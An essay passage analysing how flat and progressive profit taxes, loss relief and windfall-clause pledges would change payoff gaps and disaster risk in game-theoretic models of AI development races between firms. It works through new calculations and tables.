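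Their other historical cases are less convincing. They explain the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as a private-information race, in which the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The journal article presents the Soviet boasts as an attempt to discourage the Americans from competing. In an August 2023 manuscript of the same paper, however, Emery-Xu and colleagues say the Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so took their time. The model seems able to fit either account. Building many missiles is also different from cutting precautions on a single dangerous invention. The Sputnik launch in October 1957 fits better. It showed that the two states were close, and the United States, which had been in no hurry, launched its own satellite four months later.

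Whether close rivals are the most dangerous depends on how the race is modeled. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states decide when to deploy a risky technology, and a state that is behind may deploy it before anyone has learned how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the leader always becomes more careful as its lead grows.

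AI companies today probably fall somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, because they can test what their rivals sell but not what their rivals are still developing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are slow to see whether a rival has stopped can end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up first.

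## When a flat profit tax narrows the gap and when it does not

In Armstrong's race, teams choose only how careful to be, and payoffs affect that choice only through the payoff gap. A profit tax that leaves the gap unchanged also leaves the risk of disaster unchanged, however much money it raises. A flat, or proportional, tax applies only to profits, while W, L and D also include things such as wages, prestige or the fear of dying in an accident. The tax's effect on the gap depends on which of the three payoffs include these other things.

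### The test

Because W − L equals (W − D) − (L − D), the payoff gap can also be written as

e = 1 − (L − D) / (W − D).

L − D is what a losing team forfeits if the winner's AI causes a disaster. In the standard example, L − D is 20 and W − D is 100, so the fraction is 0.2 and the gap is 0.8. If a tax reduced W − D by 40% and L − D by 25%, they would fall to 60 and 15, the fraction would rise to 0.25, and the gap would narrow to 0.75. If the tax reduced both by the same proportion, the fraction and the gap would not change.

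A tax therefore narrows the gap only if it cuts W − D by a larger proportion than L − D.

A 50% tax on the standard example has no effect on the gap because it cuts both differences by half, even though it takes 50 from a winner and only 10 from a loser.

The table applies a 50% flat tax (t = 0.5) to five versions of the standard example. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss taxes, so these are new calculations from their formulas. The last column gives the disaster risk for two teams with μ = 1 when each team knows neither its own capability nor the other's.

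| Version | W, L, D before tax | W, L, D after tax | Payoff gap | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every payoff is taxed profit | 100, 20, 0 | 50, 10, 0 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 37.5% → 37.5% |
| The loser's payoff is untaxed | 100, 20, 0 | 50, 20, 0 | 0.80 → 0.60 | 37.5% → 16.7% |
| A disaster costs the owners another 100 | 100, 20, −100 | 50, 10, −100 | 0.40 → 0.27 | 0% → 0% |
| The firm has an untaxed 10 after a disaster | 100, 20, 10 | 50, 10, 10 | 0.89 → 1.00 | 43.8% → 50% |
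| Winning also brings an untaxed 50 | 150, 20, 0 | 100, 10, 0 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 42.3% → 44.4% |

### When every payoff is taxed profit

If all three payoffs are taxed profit and a disaster leaves nothing, a 50% tax halves everything a team could gain or lose. The team's choice of safety level stays the same, as it would if every payoff doubled. This is true at any tax rate below 100%.

This would roughly describe two profitable companies that pay tax in the same country, have owners who care only about money, and would lose the AI business but nothing else in a disaster.

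The formula that Bova and colleagues use for the Windfall Clause gives the same result if firms think they get no benefit at all from the donated money. Pledging any share q then only scales down the payoffs, and the gap stays the same. In their model, the clause makes firms safer only because they place some value on what the donations pay for. A tax has no such effect if the teams place no value on its revenue.

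The tax's neutrality is also fragile, because at very high rates even small untaxed rewards start to matter. Suppose the winner earns 100 in profit, the loser earns 20, and winning also brings prestige worth 1, which the tax cannot reach. Without a tax, the gap is 0.80 of the winner's payoff. A 99% tax leaves the winner with 1 in profit and 1 in prestige and the loser with 0.2, so the gap rises to 0.90.

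### When the loser's payoff is untaxed

A profit tax does not apply to everything a team gets when a rival wins. The founders and engineers of a losing developer might take well-paid jobs at the winner, and their wages would be subject to income tax, not the profit tax. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the first mover's advantage is small or because a disaster would threaten the wider economy they care about. The second reason has little to do with the loser's own profits.

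In this version, the tax cuts W − D from 100 to 50 and leaves L − D at 20. The gap narrows to 0.6 and the risk falls by more than half. With a 60% tax, the winner would keep 40, the gap would be 0.5, and both teams would take full precautions. At tax rates above 80%, each team would rather lose than win.

A profit tax still helps, but less, if the untaxed payoff is a general share in a richer economy, because the winner gets that share too and the tax doesn't reduce it. Suppose the winner's payoff of 100 is 80 in profit and 20 in general benefits, and the loser gets only the 20. After a 50% tax the winner has 40 + 20 = 60 and the loser still has 20, so the gap is 0.67 instead of 0.6 and the risk is 25%.

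### When a disaster costs more than lost profit

In the standard example, the owners' worst outcome is earning nothing. D can fall to −100, and the gap to 0.40, if they fear dying, going to prison, or having an AI disaster ruin their other businesses.

The tax halves W and L but does not change the extra 100. W − D falls by a quarter, from 200 to 150, while L − D falls by only a twelfth, from 120 to 110, so the gap narrows to 0.27. In this case the tax works like a smaller market, reducing what firms can win but not the harm they fear.

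When nobody's capability is known, two teams with μ = 1 are fully careful with or without the tax. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the tax lowers the risk from 35% to 24% under Armstrong's formula. If each team knows only its own capability, the tax lowers the risk from 52% to 47%.

For a company with other businesses, the effect depends on which profits are taxed. A tax on AI profits alone would leave the full value of its search engine or cloud business at stake, so the gap would narrow as in the table. A 50% tax on all its profits would also halve what it could lose in those businesses, so D would be −50 and the gap would be 40/100, the same 0.40 as without a tax.

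### When something survives the disaster

The tax makes the race more dangerous if the firm ends up with something untaxed after a disaster. Before the tax, a losing team has 20 if the rival's AI is harmless and 10 if it causes a disaster, so it has some interest in the rival being careful. After a 50% tax, it has 10 either way, so L − D falls from 10 to 0. W − D falls from 90 to 40, and the gap is 1. At a higher tax rate, a losing team would do better after a disaster than after a rival's success.

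The 10 has to be something the firm gets because of the disaster. Money the owners have already taken out of the company does not count, because they have it in all three outcomes and it cancels out. A government rescue, an insurance payment or severance pay that falls due when the company collapses would count. So would the proceeds from selling chips and data centres to a buyer in another industry, if the sale makes no profit.

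This version requires a disaster that a firm can survive, such as a serious accident followed by a ban on the technology, so it is a poor model of human extinction. The danger comes from taxing success but not what the firm keeps after a disaster. If the tax also took half of what the firm keeps, D would be 5 and the gap would stay at 0.89.

### When the winner gets more than money

A founder may want to be remembered as the first to build a very capable AI, or to decide how people use it. A government in a race may care mostly about military advantage. Bova and colleagues write that the prize in their model could also be market share or economic power. They assume that a winner can give away part of any such prize, but a profit tax can collect only money.

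If winning brings an untaxed 50 in status or power, a 50% tax cuts W − D by a third, from 150 to 100, and L − D by half, from 20 to 10. The gap therefore widens slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. As the tax rate approaches 100%, the gap approaches 1, because L − D approaches 0 while the winner keeps the untaxed 50.

A profit tax can still narrow the gap when some rewards are untaxed. Suppose the runner-up also gets some status, worth 25 to them and 50 to the winner. Before the tax, W is 150 and L is 45, so the gap is 0.70. After the tax, W is 100 and L is 35, so the gap is 0.65. The gap narrows because status is shared more equally than profits in this example.

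By the same reasoning, for most mixtures of money and other things, the overall gap is an average of the gap in taxed profits alone and the gap in untaxed rewards alone, weighted by how much each adds to W − D. When the loser gets no status, profit has a gap of 0.8 and a weight of 100, while status has a gap of 1 and a weight of 50. A 50% tax lowers the weight on profit to 50, which raises the overall gap from 0.87 to 0.90. When the owners lose an extra 100 in a disaster, that loss has a gap of 0 because winner and loser avoid it equally, so the tax moves the overall gap towards 0.

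A flat tax narrows the gap if the untaxed rewards are less winner-take-all than the profits. The average works only if the untaxed rewards make winning better than a disaster. The original test still works if only the loser has an untaxed payoff, or if a firm would have something left after a disaster. Nobody has measured how much the leaders of AI companies value being first for its own sake, and their public statements are weak evidence because few people would admit to seeking glory.

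### How the law treats losses

The United States taxes corporations' taxable income at a flat 21%, according to the IRS. At that rate, the five versions in the table would have gaps of 0.80, 0.75, 0.35, 0.92 and 0.88. Each gap moves in the same direction as with a 50% tax, but not as far. If the loser's payoff is untaxed, for example, the disaster risk would fall from 37.5% to 33%, compared with 16.7% under a 50% tax.

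A completely flat tax would apply to losses too, so at a 21% rate a company that lost $100 would receive $21 from the government. In the United States, a company that makes a loss instead pays no tax for that year, and under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1139* (2025) it can carry the loss forward indefinitely and deduct it from later profits. For losses since 2018, the deduction can't exceed 80% of a later year's taxable income. Only farming businesses and non-life insurers can carry new losses back to reclaim tax they paid in earlier years.

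These limits make the tax heavier for companies with uneven profits. Keightley (2020), in *The Tax Treatment and Economics of Net Operating Losses*, compares two firms that each earn $50 million over two years. One earns $25 million a year and pays $10.5 million in tax. The other earns $75 million and then loses $25 million, and without a refund for the loss it pays $15.75 million. It can still save $5.25 million in tax later if it earns enough, but Keightley notes that firms usually prefer a refund because it is quicker and more certain.

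In a race, a flat profit tax usually narrows the gap if it does not fully refund losses. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 if it wins, a loss of 10 if a rival wins and a loss of 50 after a disaster. Before tax, the gap is (100 + 10)/(100 + 50), or 0.73. A 50% tax that refunded half of every loss would change the payoffs to 50, −5 and −25, leaving the gap at 0.73. With no relief for losses, the payoffs would be 50, −10 and −50, and the gap would be 0.60. The gap narrows because the tax halves the profit from winning but leaves both losses unchanged.

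Carrying losses forward narrows the gap a little more, because only a firm that survives can use them. If the losing developer soon earned enough to recover half of its loss, its payoff would be −5, while a firm ruined by a disaster would still have −50, and the gap would be 55/100, or 0.55. If the firm had to wait years for the relief, the gap would be between 0.55 and 0.60. At the actual American rate of 21%, the corresponding range is 0.67 to 0.69, so these rules move the gap by only about 0.05.

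Losses from before the race was won have the opposite effect, because a developer can deduct them once it becomes profitable. If it has 300 in old losses and then earns 100 a year, it can deduct 80 in each of the first three years and pays 4.2 in tax each time. In the fourth year it deducts the last 60 and pays 8.4. Over these four years it pays 21 in tax instead of 84, and after that it pays 21 a year.

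Losers that never make a profit get much less from their old losses. They could sell themselves to a profitable company, but the IRS warns that the law may limit how much income the old losses can offset after a change of ownership. Relief for old losses therefore mostly raises W. In the version where the loser's payoff is untaxed, old losses of 40 would reduce the winner's tax bill at a 50% rate from 50 to 30. The winner would keep 70, and the gap would be 0.71 instead of 0.60. For developers that are still unprofitable, a tax on eventual profits might therefore have a weaker effect at first than its rate suggests.

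The owners' own taxes complicate this further. According to the IRS's *Publication 542, Corporations* (2024), a company that holds shares in a failed developer can deduct its loss on them only from capital gains. It can apply any remaining loss to gains from the three previous years or the next five. A large investor with plenty of gains therefore recovers part of its loss from a disaster, which weakens its reason to insist on caution, while an investor with no gains in any of those years recovers nothing.

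Congress has also changed the rules often. It abolished most refunds for losses in 2017, then passed a temporary measure during the pandemic that let companies carry losses from 2018, 2019 and 2020 back five years (Internal Revenue Code, *Net operating loss deduction*). Restoring refunds would help a company like Alphabet, which has paid a lot of tax, but not a developer that has never paid any. Keightley's practical reason for allowing only carryforwards is that some firms would otherwise invent losses on paper to collect refunds.

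### Sharing the risk with the state

Domar and Musgrave (1944), in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking*, argued that a proportional tax with full relief for losses leads investors in ordinary risky assets to take more risk in total. Hlouskova and Tsigaris (2020) call this one of the most robust findings in theoretical public finance.

Suppose an investor puts 100 into a venture that will either gain 40 or lose 20, and keeps the rest of their money in cash that earns nothing. A 50% tax with full loss relief turns this into a gain of 20 or a loss of 10, because the state takes half of the gain and refunds half of the loss. An investor who liked the original gamble can get it back by putting in 200. The venture will then gain 80 or lose 40, which after tax is a gain of 40 or a loss of 20, as before. Domar and Musgrave distinguish the investor's private risk, which hasn't changed, from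 the total risk, which has doubled. The state bears the other half of the total risk.

In an AI race too, a tax with full loss relief means the state shares losses as well as profits. If a disaster costs a developer's owners another 100 and the state refunds half of it, D is −50 after the tax instead of −100. The payoff gap is then 40/100, or 0.40, the same as without a tax. Full relief therefore removes the whole benefit the table shows for this version.

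The rest of the argument does not carry over so neatly. An investor can respond to the tax by doubling the stake, but a team in Armstrong's model can't enter the race twice or double the prize. It can only choose its safety level. If each extra unit of profit is worth the same to the team, a tax with full loss relief has no effect on its choice. (A firm that also decides how much to spend has a choice closer to the investor's.)

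A flat profit tax can widen the gap if the team is averse to risk, so that each extra unit of profit is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose a profit of x gives a payoff of 1 − exp(−x/50). Profits of 100, 20 and 0 then give payoffs of 0.86, 0.33 and 0, and the gap is (0.86 − 0.33)/0.86 = 0.62. This is below 0.8 because a team that already has 20 cares less about the next 80. A 50% tax cuts the profits to 50, 10 and 0 and the payoffs to 0.63, 0.18 and 0. The gap rises to 0.71 because the team behaves more like one that doesn't mind risk when the sums are smaller. The disaster risk in the no-information race rises from 19% to 30%. If the payoff were the square root of the profit instead, the tax would not change the gap, so the effect depends on the kind of risk aversion.

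The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, warned that limiting loss relief by not letting companies carry losses back could increase the tax burden on risky investments and so presumably reduce innovation. This is a real drawback for most start-ups, because investors bear most of the losses when a venture fails and other people often benefit when it succeeds. But a careless AI developer also puts everyone else at risk, so making it bear its own losses in full is an advantage, at least for its choice of safety level. The Congressional Research Service added that further incentives to take risks could be unnecessary in an extremely strong boom, when investors are already taking enough risks.

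Weisbach (2002), in *Taxation and Risk Taking with Multiple Tax Rates*, finds that taxing some assets less than others generally acts like a tax on the risk-free return combined with a subsidy for buying the lower-taxed assets. The comparison with untaxed status is loose, because nobody can buy the glory of being first on a market. But a high tax on profits does make the untaxed rewards of winning a larger part of what a developer has to gain, and that probably influences which people and projects stay in the race.

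Full loss relief is also impossible for the worst accidents, so a profit tax leaves the owners with as much to fear from them as before. The state can refund part of a company's financial loss, with money from taxpayers who may have been harmed by the same accident. But it can't compensate owners who are killed, and after a large enough disaster there may be no government left to pay.

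## Progressive taxes, shared revenue and who must be covered

Unlike a flat tax, a progressive tax narrows the payoff gap even when both firms care only about profit. Suppose a government takes 50% of any profit above 40 in the standard example. The winner earns 100, so it pays 30 and keeps 70, while the loser earns 20 and pays nothing. The gap falls from 0.8 to 50/70, or 0.71.

This assumes the firms get none of the 30 the government collects. If the government gives 15 to each firm, the winner ends up with 85 and the loser with 35, and the gap falls to 50/85, or 0.59. If it gives all 30 to the loser, the payoffs are 70 and 50, and the gap is 20/70, or 0.29.

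The disaster risks below are again new calculations from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, for two teams and μ = 1.

| | Payoff gap | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.80 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Tax, firms get nothing back | 0.71 | 30% | 61% | 54% |
| Tax, firms split the revenue | 0.59 | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Tax, loser gets all the revenue | 0.29 | 0% | 48% | 26% |

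Most of the reductions in risk are modest. A tax that takes almost a third of the winner's profit lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points if the teams know nobody's capability, by 4 points if they know everyone's and by 2 points if each knows only its own. Splitting the revenue raises those reductions to 22.5, 11 and 5 points. Only the policy in the last row changes the race a great deal, and it would require a government to give the winner's money to the losing company.

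A higher rate doesn't help much either. If the government took everything above 40, the winner would keep 40 and the gap would be 0.5. That would remove the risk only if the teams knew nothing about capabilities. Otherwise the risk would stay at 42% or more.

The threshold matters as well as the rate. At a rate of 50%, the gap is smallest, 0.67, when the tax starts at exactly 20, the loser's profit. A threshold of 10 would also tax the loser and give a gap of 0.73, while a threshold of 80 would take little from the winner and give a gap of 0.78. A government setting the threshold years ahead would have to guess the loser's profit.

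The firms' share of the revenue helps less when there are more firms to divide it. With five firms, each would get 6 instead of 15, and the no-information risk would fall only from 75% to 70%, compared with 72% for the tax without any sharing. The payments also have to stop if there is a disaster. If the government promised each firm 15 whatever happened, the payoffs would be 85, 35 and 15, and the gap would be back at 0.71. Paying out only what the tax brings in ensures that the payments stop, since a disaster leaves no profits to tax.

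### The Windfall Clause

AI firms could also agree among themselves to give up a large part of the winner's profit. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that firms sign such an agreement before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea in a longer report of the same name.

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of world output. A firm owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In 2020 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm they found above the lowest bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output that year.

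O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. A runner-up that earned $1 trillion that year would owe about $7 billion. If neither firm cared what the donations paid for, the payoff gap would then fall only from 0.80 to 0.78, and the no-information risk from 37.5% to about 36%. O'Keefe and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they did not design the schedule to slow a race. They wanted to cushion people who lose their jobs to AI and to spread its wealth, with rates low enough for firms to sign and keep investing.

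### How a pledge changes the race

Bova and colleagues add such a pledge to Armstrong's race, but they leave out the brackets and let the winner give away a share q of the whole prize. They also add a number for how much firms dislike the donations, which they call "donation enmity" (d here). A firm values the donated money as much as its own winnings if d is 0, and no more than a disaster if d is 1.

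On the rescaled payoffs, where a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − e and a disaster 0, the winner keeps 1 − q and values the donated part at q(1 − d). Its payoff is

(1 − q) + q(1 − d) = 1 − qd.

The loser's payoff also has two parts. It feels the same as before about the part the winner keeps, and it values the donated part as the winner does:

(1 − q)(1 − e) + q(1 − d).

The difference between the two payoffs is (1 − q)e, so the new gap is

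e × (1 − q) / (1 − qd).

Suppose the gap is 0.8 and firms pledge half the prize. The gap falls to 0.4 if d is 0 and to 0.53 if d is 0.5. If d is 1, it stays at 0.8, as it does under a flat tax on profits alone.

The progressive tax does better than that, since it narrows the gap to 0.71 even when the firms get nothing back. The results differ because the pledge in Bova's model also shrinks the loser's payoff, as if the loser's stake were a share in the winner's success, while in the tax example the loser's 20 is its own profit, which the tax doesn't touch. If a tax takes a share q of the winner's payoff and nothing from the loser, the gap becomes (e − q) / (1 − qd). With q = 0.3, that gives 0.71 when d is 1 and 0.59 when d is 0.5, the same as splitting the 30 in cash. Bova's formula gives 0.80 and 0.66 for the same values. A real loser's payoff probably combines its own profit with a share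 in the winner's success, so the effect of a tax would lie between the two.

Sharing the prize also helps in a quite different kind of race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players who each decide when to deploy a very capable AI. A disaster would hurt both equally, so its harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Players therefore deploy under some conditions in which they expect to lose by it, and the worse the disaster, the more common those conditions are. In Armstrong's race, a worse disaster instead narrows the gap and makes teams more careful, because a team's own precautions change the chance of disaster. Tan finds that players no longer deploy at an expected loss if the winner shares a large enough part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause.

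### When firms would want to sign

A firm that signs the pledge gives up money, so Bova and colleagues ask when signing would still benefit it. They first suppose that firms decide before anyone knows who is more capable, but expect to learn everyone's capability once the race is under way. With two firms, μ = 2 and a gap of 0.5, the risk of disaster without a pledge is 23%, and a firm's expected payoff is about 0.58 of a safe win. If the firms pledge everything, they have nothing left to race for, so the winner takes full precautions and each firm gets 1 − d for certain. This exceeds 0.58 as long as d is at most about 0.4.

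The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because the firms then have less to give up. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a pledge is 45% and the limit on d is about 0.67. A firm with a gap of 0.5 and d between 0.5 and that limit would sign even though it would rather see a rival win than see the money go to the chosen causes. In the standard example the limit is about 0.75. Both limits are calculated from the paper's formula. When capability matters so much that the race is nearly always safe, firms with a gap of 0.5 still gain from a full pledge if d is below 0.25, because it insures each of them against losing.

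Bova and colleagues sensibly warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous in order to get firms to negotiate. If the talks then failed, everyone would be worse off than before.

Bova and colleagues test whether a firm would back out once it learns that it is ahead by looking at pledges made when all capabilities are public. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and the gap is 0.8. Its safety level is then 0.25, and on the scale of the standard example it expects 25 while the runner-up expects 5. If d is 0.5, a pledge of about 86% of the prize narrows the gap to 0.2. The leader can then take every precaution and still win, and it expects 57 while the runner-up expects 46. In general, the leader gains from a pledge of this kind if d is at most 1 / (1 + s), where s is its safety level without the pledge. If d is at most 0.5, every leader that isn't already fully safe gains.

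A late pledge can guarantee full safety with less than the whole prize because the firms already know how close the race is. An early pledge must cover the whole prize, because nothing less guarantees full safety in the closest races.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing late is worse, because once a firm has a clear prospect of a windfall, signing becomes expensive and the firm will probably refuse. The two groups disagree because they count different things. O'Keefe and colleagues weigh the cost of the donations against goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. Bova and colleagues add the benefit of a safer race, which is large when two firms are close. But that benefit depends on the runner-up signing too, and on the leader's managers believing that the disaster risk is high and that the pledge would lower it.

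### From a voluntary pledge to a compulsory tax

In Bova's model a tax works like a pledge, with the tax rate t in place of q and d measuring how little firms value what the government does with the money. The gap, and therefore the risk, is the same whether or not the firms agreed to pay. If the government sets the rate before anyone knows who will lead, the tax has the same weakness as an early pledge. At t = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the gap in the standard example falls to 0.53 and the risk under public information falls from 59% to 44%, but only a rate of 100% would guarantee full safety.

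The conditions for signing still indicate whether the firms would lobby against the rule, though they no longer decide whether it exists. In the progressive tax example with public information, each firm expects a payoff of about 25 without the tax and about 20 with it if the revenue goes elsewhere. If the firms split the revenue, each expects about 32. The safer race is worth more to them than the tax they pay only if they get some of the revenue back.

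A national tax may also buy less safety per unit of money because of who receives the revenue. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a national tax would mostly benefit that nation's citizens, whereas a clause could spread the money around the world. They raise this as a matter of fairness and good use of funds, but in the race model it also affects safety, because a foreign firm that expects nothing from another country's budget has a d close to 1. Bova and colleagues assume that all firms have the same d, so their model does not include this difference.

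Who controls the money also matters. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the possibility that a chief executive would direct the donations. Bova's formula assumes that a firm values a rival's donations as much as its own, which fails if the chief executive values that control. Suppose she owns a tenth of her company, and winning is worth 10 to her and losing is worth 2, so her gap is 0.8. A clause then gives away 30 of the winner's 100, which lowers the value of her shares to 7 but lets her decide where the 30 goes. If that power is worth 15 to her, winning is now worth 22 and her gap rises to 0.91, so the clause has made her more reckless. The systems that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch avoid this problem by paying the money to bodies outside the firm. A tax avoids it too, unless the winner can influence how the government spends the money.

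A pledge can cover firms in different countries, which is hard to do by law. A tax applies only in the country that passes it, or in the group of countries that agree on it. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no firm risks being the only one that pays.

### The runner-up sets the leader's safety

With public information, the limit on the leader's safety, Δ/e, comes from the runner-up's choice between overtaking and staying behind. If the two firms have different payoff gaps, the leader's safety level is therefore

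s = Δ / (the runner-up's payoff gap),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1. The leader's own gap does not appear. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that teams could have different levels of enmity, but they do not work through the case. The formula and the examples that follow are a new calculation based on their argument.

With a lead of 0.2 and a gap of 0.8 for both firms, the leader's safety level is 0.25, as before. The 50% tax on profits above 40 has these effects:

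| Who pays if they win | Runner-up's gap | Leader's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Only the leader | 0.80 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Only the runner-up | 0.71 | 0.28 | 72% |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.28 | 72% |

If the tax applies only to the leader, it collects 30 and makes nobody safer. The runner-up would keep the full 100 if it overtook, so the leader still has to hurry to stay ahead. If the tax applies only to the runner-up, it collects nothing, because the runner-up loses. But it makes the leader a little safer, because the runner-up would gain less by overtaking.

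Sharing the tax revenue can change the runner-up's incentives even when the runner-up isn't taxed. If the government taxes only the leader and gives 15 of the 30 to the runner-up, the runner-up gets 35 if it loses and 100 if it wins. Its gap is 0.65, and the leader's safety rises to 0.31. If the runner-up gets all 30, its gap is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4. Compensating the runner-up raises the leader's safety more than taxing the leader does.

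A law that applied only to the current market leader, or only to firms that are already very profitable, would therefore miss the firm whose incentives matter most. The tax has to cover every firm that might be close behind at the end, including small ones with no profits yet. It can have a high profit threshold, as long as it applies to any firm that wins. An exemption for start-ups or small companies could leave a gap in coverage if a firm could still use it after winning.

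The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is consistent with this, since players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

The leader's own tax matters more when the teams know nobody's capability, because either might win. In that case, if only one of the two firms pays the tax, Armstrong's rules give an equilibrium in which safety levels rise from 0.625 to about 0.68 for the taxed firm and 0.66 for the untaxed one. The untaxed firm becomes more careful too, because losing to a safer rival is less bad. It also wins slightly more often than the taxed firm. The disaster risk is 33%, compared with 37.5% if neither firm pays and 30% if both do.

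### A foreign rival outside the tax

Suppose one of the two firms is in a foreign country that doesn't tax the prize. Each firm is equally likely to be the more capable one, and both know who is ahead. When the home firm leads, the foreign firm is the runner-up with a gap of 0.8, and the tax does nothing for safety. When the foreign firm leads, the home firm is the runner-up with a gap of 0.71, and the foreign firm takes a little more care. The average risk is about 57%, compared with 59% without a tax and 54% if both countries had one. The home country's tax alone therefore brings half the safety gain of a tax in both countries, and only in races that its own firm loses.

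These calculations hold capabilities fixed, but a one-sided tax could also shift investment to untaxed firms. O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the objection that investors will prefer firms outside the clause, which can offer them more of the windfall. They tentatively answer that the clause could pay out shares instead of cash, while the firm keeps the right to issue new shares with a prior claim on the profits. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* objects that a prior claim helps mainly in a bankruptcy, when the firm would owe nothing under the clause anyway. An investment is worth the future cash it will bring in, and the clause takes some of that cash when the company does very well. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to a one-sided tax.

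If investors did move, the effect on safety would depend on which firm was ahead. Suppose the home firm leads by 0.2 and loses enough funding to halve its lead. Its safety level would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the tax would make the race more dangerous. If the foreign firm was already ahead, the same shift would widen its lead and let it be more careful. The country with the tax would then have a safer race, but no revenue and a foreign winner, which few governments would want.

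Gan finds a similar limit to acting alone in a model where labs choose how much computing power to put into research. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs, its rivals slow only part of the way, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. This result is about pace rather than taxes, but the reason is similar, since rivals outside the rule still have a prize to win.

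A country might still reach a foreign firm by taxing the profits it makes in that country's market. Suppose the firm would earn 100 by winning, 30 of it in that country, and the government took half of the 30. The firm would then keep 85. If its profit from losing stayed at 20, its gap would be 0.76. This tax would have about 40% of the effect of covering the firm fully. A government with a larger market can influence foreign firms more this way.

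### Could anyone make the winner pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a firm that owed much under the clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world. To avoid paying, they write, it could win every lawsuit, find gaps in the contract, or bribe or threaten lawmakers, judges, witnesses and police.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply with several precautions. The contract could name courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing their decisions. The bodies that distribute the money could own part of the firm, and the firm could agree in advance to pay their legal fees. These bodies could also have a right to use any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court. Small payments at lower profit levels would get the firm used to paying and make it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that the clause itself would slightly reduce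 the firm's power. They concede that none of this could completely prevent evasion, and that whether the rule of law survives very advanced AI depends on much more than one contract.

They worry less about ordinary tax planning. They would count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. If the firm sold its AI to a buyer outside the clause, the sale price would count as profit, so selling at a fair price would save its shareholders nothing.

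A tax is easier to enforce than a windfall clause in some ways. A charity that wasn't paid under the clause would have to sue for damages, a difficulty that *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* examines, while the state is a single creditor with its own inspectors and courts. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that firms might comply with a tax more reliably than with the clause. But a firm could lobby to repeal a tax, which it can't do with a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect that a tax would be much harder to pass after a firm has earned its windfall, because the firm would have that money to spend on resisting it.

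In the race models, a tax affects safety only if the teams expect it when they choose how careful to be. If the two firms in the standard example see an even chance that the government will collect, the expected tax on the winner is 15 instead of 30. The gap is then 0.76 and the no-information risk is 35%, compared with 30% under a certain tax. If the firms expect the tax and the winner later escapes it, the public loses the revenue, but the firms have already raced at the higher level of safety.

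A flat tax that only the loser pays is worse than no tax. Suppose the teams expect the winner to be strong enough to avoid a 50% tax while the loser pays in full. The winner then has 100 and the loser 10, so the gap rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the no-information risk from 37.5% to 44%. A tax that starts above the loser's profit avoids this problem because the loser owes nothing whether or not the winner pays.

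## Races in which firms choose how fast to go or when to stop

In Armstrong's race, each team picks a safety level once and earns nothing until somebody wins. Real AI developers already earn money from their existing models and repeatedly decide whether to build a more capable one. Two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh model that repeated decision. In a third paper, by Gan, each lab sets one pace for the whole race and receives its payoff only at the end. None of the three papers analyses a tax, so the tax results below are new calculations from their formulas. In all three models, a flat tax on everything a firm earns changes nothing, while a tax that takes a larger share of larger profits slows the race.

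### When one more step pays

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each stops permanently. Each firm earns profit continuously, and this profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives given that none has happened yet, depends only on the frontier, meaning the more advanced of the two technologies. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits with no risk of disaster.

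A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the proportional gain in its profit from one more small step is larger than the chance of disaster. Suppose the firm earns 100 a year and values a steady stream of profit at ten times the yearly amount, so that stopping now is worth 1,000. One more step would permanently raise its profit by 0.8% and carry a 0.5% chance of a disaster that wipes out the firm's value. The firm takes the step because the gain of 8 is larger than the expected loss of 5. If it valued the stream at twenty times the yearly amount, both figures would double and its decision would be the same.

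In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises the value of the prize a firm competes for and also raises its share of that prize. When the firms are level, the two effects add up to a proportional gain of 0.8 per unit of technology, 0.3 from the larger prize and 0.5 from the larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40% per unit. Their formulas then give these stopping points:

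| | Frontier when development stops | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms agree on the best common stopping point | 1.0 | 22% |
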